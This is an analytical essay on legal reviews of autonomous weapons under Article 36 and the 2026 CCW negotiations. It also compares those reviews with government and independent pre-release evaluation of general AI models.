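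Copeland also divides the review into three stages. Reviewers first tell designers what the law requires, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful in service. Australia included the functional step in the third part of its revised guide. In March 2024, Copeland expected a trial of 12 to 24 months.

The functional approach fits the changed question well because it examines the targeting work that a human used to do. Goussac and Liivoja supported it in 2025, partly because overly legalistic arguments about whether software is a "weapon" or "new" can make reviews less useful. A state could instead examine targeting software because it performs a task that the law regulates, whatever its label. The hardest step is choosing the standard of compliance. Copeland tells reviewers to identify one, but somebody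 still has to decide whether an error rate of 1 per cent is low enough.

Reviewers also need people who can interpret the evidence. Boulanin recommends technical training for military lawyers and legal instruction for engineers, so that the law can influence a design before it is expensive to change. Boulanin and Verbruggen went further in a 2017 SIPRI report on emerging technologies, writing that reviewers need a "good grasp" of fields including computer science and robotics (quoted in Buchan). Few lawyers will have this, so a mixed team is more realistic. Germany already has a project team that could help, since it supervises testing during procurement and stays with a product for its entire life.

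Boulanin suggests reducing the cost of testing by having allies cooperate on methods, or by having manufacturers run the tests under agreed conditions. The United States, for example, sent a military adviser to the manufacturer to check that testing met the agreed standard. Sharing results is harder because states may not want to reveal technical details of their weapons, and they may fear liability if another state relies on their tests.

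Private suppliers hold much of the information that a reviewer needs. Secrecy already limits access to it, and worries about liability can add to that secrecy. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that the purchase contract require suppliers to share the documents needed for a thorough legal review, and that it provide for repeated assessment as the system evolves. For the drone with fortnightly updates, such a contract could give the military advance notice of each update and the right to test it before installation or keep using the previous version. A buyer has the most leverage before it signs, which is another reason to involve the reviewer early.

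Reviewers cannot rely on documents alone, because the documents may repeat the supplier's claims. Goussac and Boulanin want states to maintain their own testing capacity or use trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which it developed with the company Advai to compare models against defence benchmarks for performance, robustness and security. A common platform like this could make retesting updated models cheaper, provided its benchmarks resemble the conditions in which troops will use the models.

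Faster purchasing makes reviews harder to organise. Through Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace, military units can buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public. Checking products before they enter the catalogue is sensible when many units buy separately, but it does not show how each unit will use them.

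### Senior approval in the United States

In addition to the legal review, the United States requires senior officials to approve the autonomous weapons covered by Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. The officials can consider policy and ethical questions that a weapons lawyer would leave aside, and they can stop a programme. But they rely on much the same test evidence as the lawyers, so their approval does not make an opaque system easier to understand.

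The definition of an autonomous weapon matters more for this procedure than for a legal review, because it helps determine which weapons go to senior officials. Boulanin showed that no existing weapon met a 2011 British definition, which required a system to understand its situation as well as a human, while several met the American one. The American wording was still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for an update rather than an overhaul.

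Goussac and Boulanin described the directive as current policy in February 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has changed it since. The department has been reorganising its work on autonomous weapons and trying to speed it up. By early July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued a memo to reform the lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

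Even if the directive remains intact, its safeguards take time, and the department is trying to field systems faster. The department's Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials said the initiative would follow the directive, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how a thorough legal, safety and ethical review would fit into that schedule.

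## Proposals to require reviews of autonomous weapons and other AI systems

The American directive applies to only one country's defence department. In Geneva, states have discussed since 2014 whether they need common rules on autonomous weapons. Their proposals have ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Governments that want no new law can offer better legal reviews instead, and those that want a treaty can ask for it to make reviews compulsory.

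In 2016, Israel praised reviews as the best instrument, while the organisation Article 36 argued that they could not replace new international rules. In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper that encouraged more states to conduct reviews and to share their experience voluntarily. In 2019, the states in the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which says that a "determination must be made" on whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. But that principle opens with "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state could accept it without taking on a new duty.

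In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States included legal reviews in a joint paper on principles and good practices. The political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers military AI in general as well as weapons. It is not binding and says only that states should take appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews", to keep their use of these systems lawful.

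### From "should" to "must"

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that worked on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, had to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Its draft, the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, repeated the question in Article 36 almost word for word, but said only that states "should" conduct reviews. It also said that states should review later modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Retraining a drone's recognition model could therefore call for a review even if the drone's purpose stayed the same. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

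This was weaker than the duty that parties to the Protocol already had. The draft listed reviews among the things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that reviews were optional. Some participants objected to this wording at an online consultation in January, as Acheson reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). In March Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. It asked them to delete the phrase so that the whole list could become the basis for legal rules.

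The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a statement a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among the paragraphs that use "must", according to a United Nations transcript. The stronger verb seems to have come with a qualification. On 3 September the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revised draft in which one paragraph, probably the one on reviews, had new wording "to address concerns over varying national obligations". The United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records that the United States asked for care because delegations belong to different treaties.

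Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, said it understood "must" to reflect existing obligations, so each state conducts the reviews in paragraph 37 only "in accordance with its own obligations". It added that its acceptance of the report did not acknowledge any settled rule of customary law, and that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

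On this reading, paragraph 37 changes very little, because parties to the Protocol are already bound by Article 36 and other states can answer that they have no such duty. Türkiye's statement also makes a customary duty harder to establish, because it is a recent and explicit denial by a state whose practice would count as evidence of custom. But Türkiye is a party to the Geneva Conventions. If Buchan is right that the duty to ensure respect for them requires a state to examine its weapons before fielding them, Türkiye's "own obligations" already include some kind of review.

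On 3 September, In Den Bosch also removed a paragraph that would have given reviews more force. The December version said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The report still prohibits the use of such weapons, but without the paragraph it does not specify what a state must do with a weapon it has already built if the reviewer rejects it.

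### The November 2026 decision

The Group's report had no legal force of its own. It recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had judged the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but had also listed the paragraph that In den Bosch later removed as one that states had to keep.

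The conference stopped short of that on 21 November. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but the decision does not specify that it will. The experts have two years to draft the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026).

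For legal reviews, whether the document will be legally binding, which is still undecided, matters more than whether it says "should" or "must". A political document that says "must" would not change the legal obligations of Türkiye, Israel and the United States. A binding protocol could create a duty that does not depend on a state's other treaties, so any state that joined would have to conduct reviews even if it had not accepted Additional Protocol I. Because the Group works by consensus, a single state can block this. A provision that restates existing obligations is therefore more likely.

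### Better reviews or common rules

Russia made the plainest case against new law at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages that could reduce harm.

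A better argument for this position than Russia's bare assertion is that a reviewer can consider, case by case, where and how a force will use an autonomous weapon, which heavily affects whether the weapon is lawful. A general prohibition is written in advance, and may rule out a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than the artillery a commander would otherwise use. Reviews can also adapt to new technology faster than a treaty that needs the agreement of more than a hundred states.

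The argument depends on states conducting reviews and doing them well, and few are known to do so. Even diligent reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same weapon, and outsiders usually cannot see why. Austria warned at the September meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. A state that wants a particular weapon also has an interest in interpreting vague rules generously.

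The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but says the law "does not provide all the answers". It also argues that with clear common rules, developers would know what to avoid before spending money on a design that later needs changing. This argument should appeal to governments and manufacturers.

In its August working paper, the ICRC asks states to keep the draft's requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for target identification, selection and engagement to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also defends a provision on traceability and explainability. The paper does not mention legal reviews by name, but these requirements would produce much of the evidence that a reviewer needs and that suppliers may be reluctant to provide.

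The paper then proposes two limits that go beyond existing law. The first would prohibit, in all circumstances, autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, because it would have to recognise wounded, sick and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects such as a civilian bus, which becomes a military target while it carries troops but may be back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes.

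Under existing law, a reviewer could approve Buchan's armed vehicle for use at low speed, over stable ground and in good weather. Under the ICRC's first limit, the reviewer would have to reject it, whatever the test results, as soon as it was clear that its target profile represented people. The limit would remove the hardest judgements from the review and leave a state much less room to favour its own weapon. It would also forbid using the vehicle in an isolated area with no civilians, where it might be lawful today. Someone who trusts reviewers to confine the vehicle to such places will see this as a serious drawback.

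The ICRC has the stronger case on weapons that target people. The conditions on Buchan's vehicle would have to hold in battle, where the weather changes and wounded soldiers lie among those still fighting, and outsiders could not check whether the reviewer had set the right conditions. The case for the second limit is less clear. A truck that carries ammunition is not military by nature, so a force could no longer use an autonomous weapon against it, even on an empty desert road.

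States would still need reviews under common rules, because each state has to check whether a particular design is prohibited, as it already does under the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Better reviews can therefore support a treaty, but they are a poor substitute for a treaty when states disagree about what the law should forbid.

### AI that is not itself a weapon

The Group's definition of an autonomous weapon may extend reviews to equipment that few people would call a weapon. Paragraph 25 of the September report refers to weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover sensors and analytical software in a network merely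 because they might contribute to an attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36, and Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this.

The consequence is not automatic, because Article 36 has its own terms and the Group called its definition a working one. A reviewer can still ask whether a component contributes directly to attacks. But a military headquarters might use a general AI model to summarise supply reports one week and sensor data about possible targets the next. Its lawyers would do better to review each new task than to decide only once whether the model is part of a weapon.

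Outside the armed forces, the closest match is a public authority that buys AI for its own use. For example, before a welfare agency buys software that selects benefit claims for fraud investigation, its lawyers could ask whether discrimination, privacy or administrative law would prohibit using the software in some or all circumstances. They could approve it on condition that an official examines every case before stopping a payment. The agency employs the people who will use the software, so it can put that condition into their instructions, much as an army puts conditions into its operating procedures.

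A company that releases a general AI model to the public does not have this control over its users. In 2026, others tried to review such models through two arrangements. In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

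In the other arrangement, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

| | Article 36 review | US early access | METR at Anthropic |
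|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon | Planned release of a top model | Continuing access to the company |
| Standard | International law that binds the state | No public legal test | METR's own assessment of risk |
| Reviewer | The state that wants the weapon | The US government | Staff of an outside non-profit |
| Power to stop deployment | A veto in some states, advice in others | Export controls, already used once | Indirect, through published criticism |
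| Disclosure | None required | Government withholds details | Reports with narrow redactions |

The American government has taken a model off the market, which few weapons reviewers have done with a weapon. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Developers cannot prepare for a standard they do not know, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied it consistently. Weapons reviews may be just as secret, but anyone can read the treaties that reviewers have to apply.

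METR's staff are more independent of the developer than a defence ministry's lawyers are of the ministry, and they can tell the public more. But they work at Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas Article 36 requires a state to conduct reviews even when they are inconvenient, at least formally.

### Existing law as the standard

An Article 36 reviewer applies rules that states have already agreed on to a new design. Some civilian AI can be reviewed in the same way. Fraud-detection software, for example, has to comply with discrimination law, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including some forms of social scoring.

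Much less law of this kind exists for the most serious risks of general models. A law may punish a person who makes a biological weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers, but it does not limit how much help with biology or programming a model may give to everyone who asks. If a government copied Article 36's procedure without first settling such questions, its reviewers would have to invent the standard themselves. They might do it well, but they would be making policy in what was supposed to be a legal review.

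Weapons reviewers also have to fill gaps, because IHL does not say what error rate is acceptable in a weapon that identifies targets. The ICRC wants specific prohibitions partly because the general rules leave so much to judgement. Still, if a reviewer finds that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in any setting, the law requires the reviewer to reject it. No comparable rule applies when a reviewer finds that a general-purpose AI model gives somewhat better advice on laboratory work than its predecessor.

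### Expected use and misuse

The other important difference is in the treatment of misuse, meaning use for purposes a system's developer forbids. A weapons review leaves most misuse aside, which is reasonable for an army that trains its soldiers, gives them orders and can prosecute those who break the law. Tests of general AI models often look specifically for misuse, such as whether a model will help a user plan a cyberattack or produce a dangerous pathogen.

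These tests might fit within Article 36 if "expected use" is read broadly. When a model has millions of users whom the developer does not know, some will predictably try to misuse it. Reviewers of military AI should already expect an enemy to try to deceive the system. Developers can similarly expect hostile users and test whether their safeguards withstand them.

The legal question works poorly after this change, however, because almost any general tool can help someone break the law. If a reviewer asks whether the law would prohibit the tool's use "in some circumstances", the answer will nearly always be yes. The reviewer needs to know how likely serious misuse is, how much the model adds to what people could do without it, and how well the safeguards work. Article 36 offers no method for weighing these factors against the benefits to everyone else.

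Arms control has generally dealt with misuse by means other than weapons reviews. In its August paper, the ICRC warns that armed groups and states may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and it treats this as a reason to prohibit such weapons altogether rather than as a risk for national reviewers to assess. Armenia asked the Group to address the risk that autonomous weapons could be diverted after a transfer, and regretted that the revised draft did not. For a general AI model, the corresponding measures would be limits on who can use its most dangerous capabilities and who can obtain a copy of the model.
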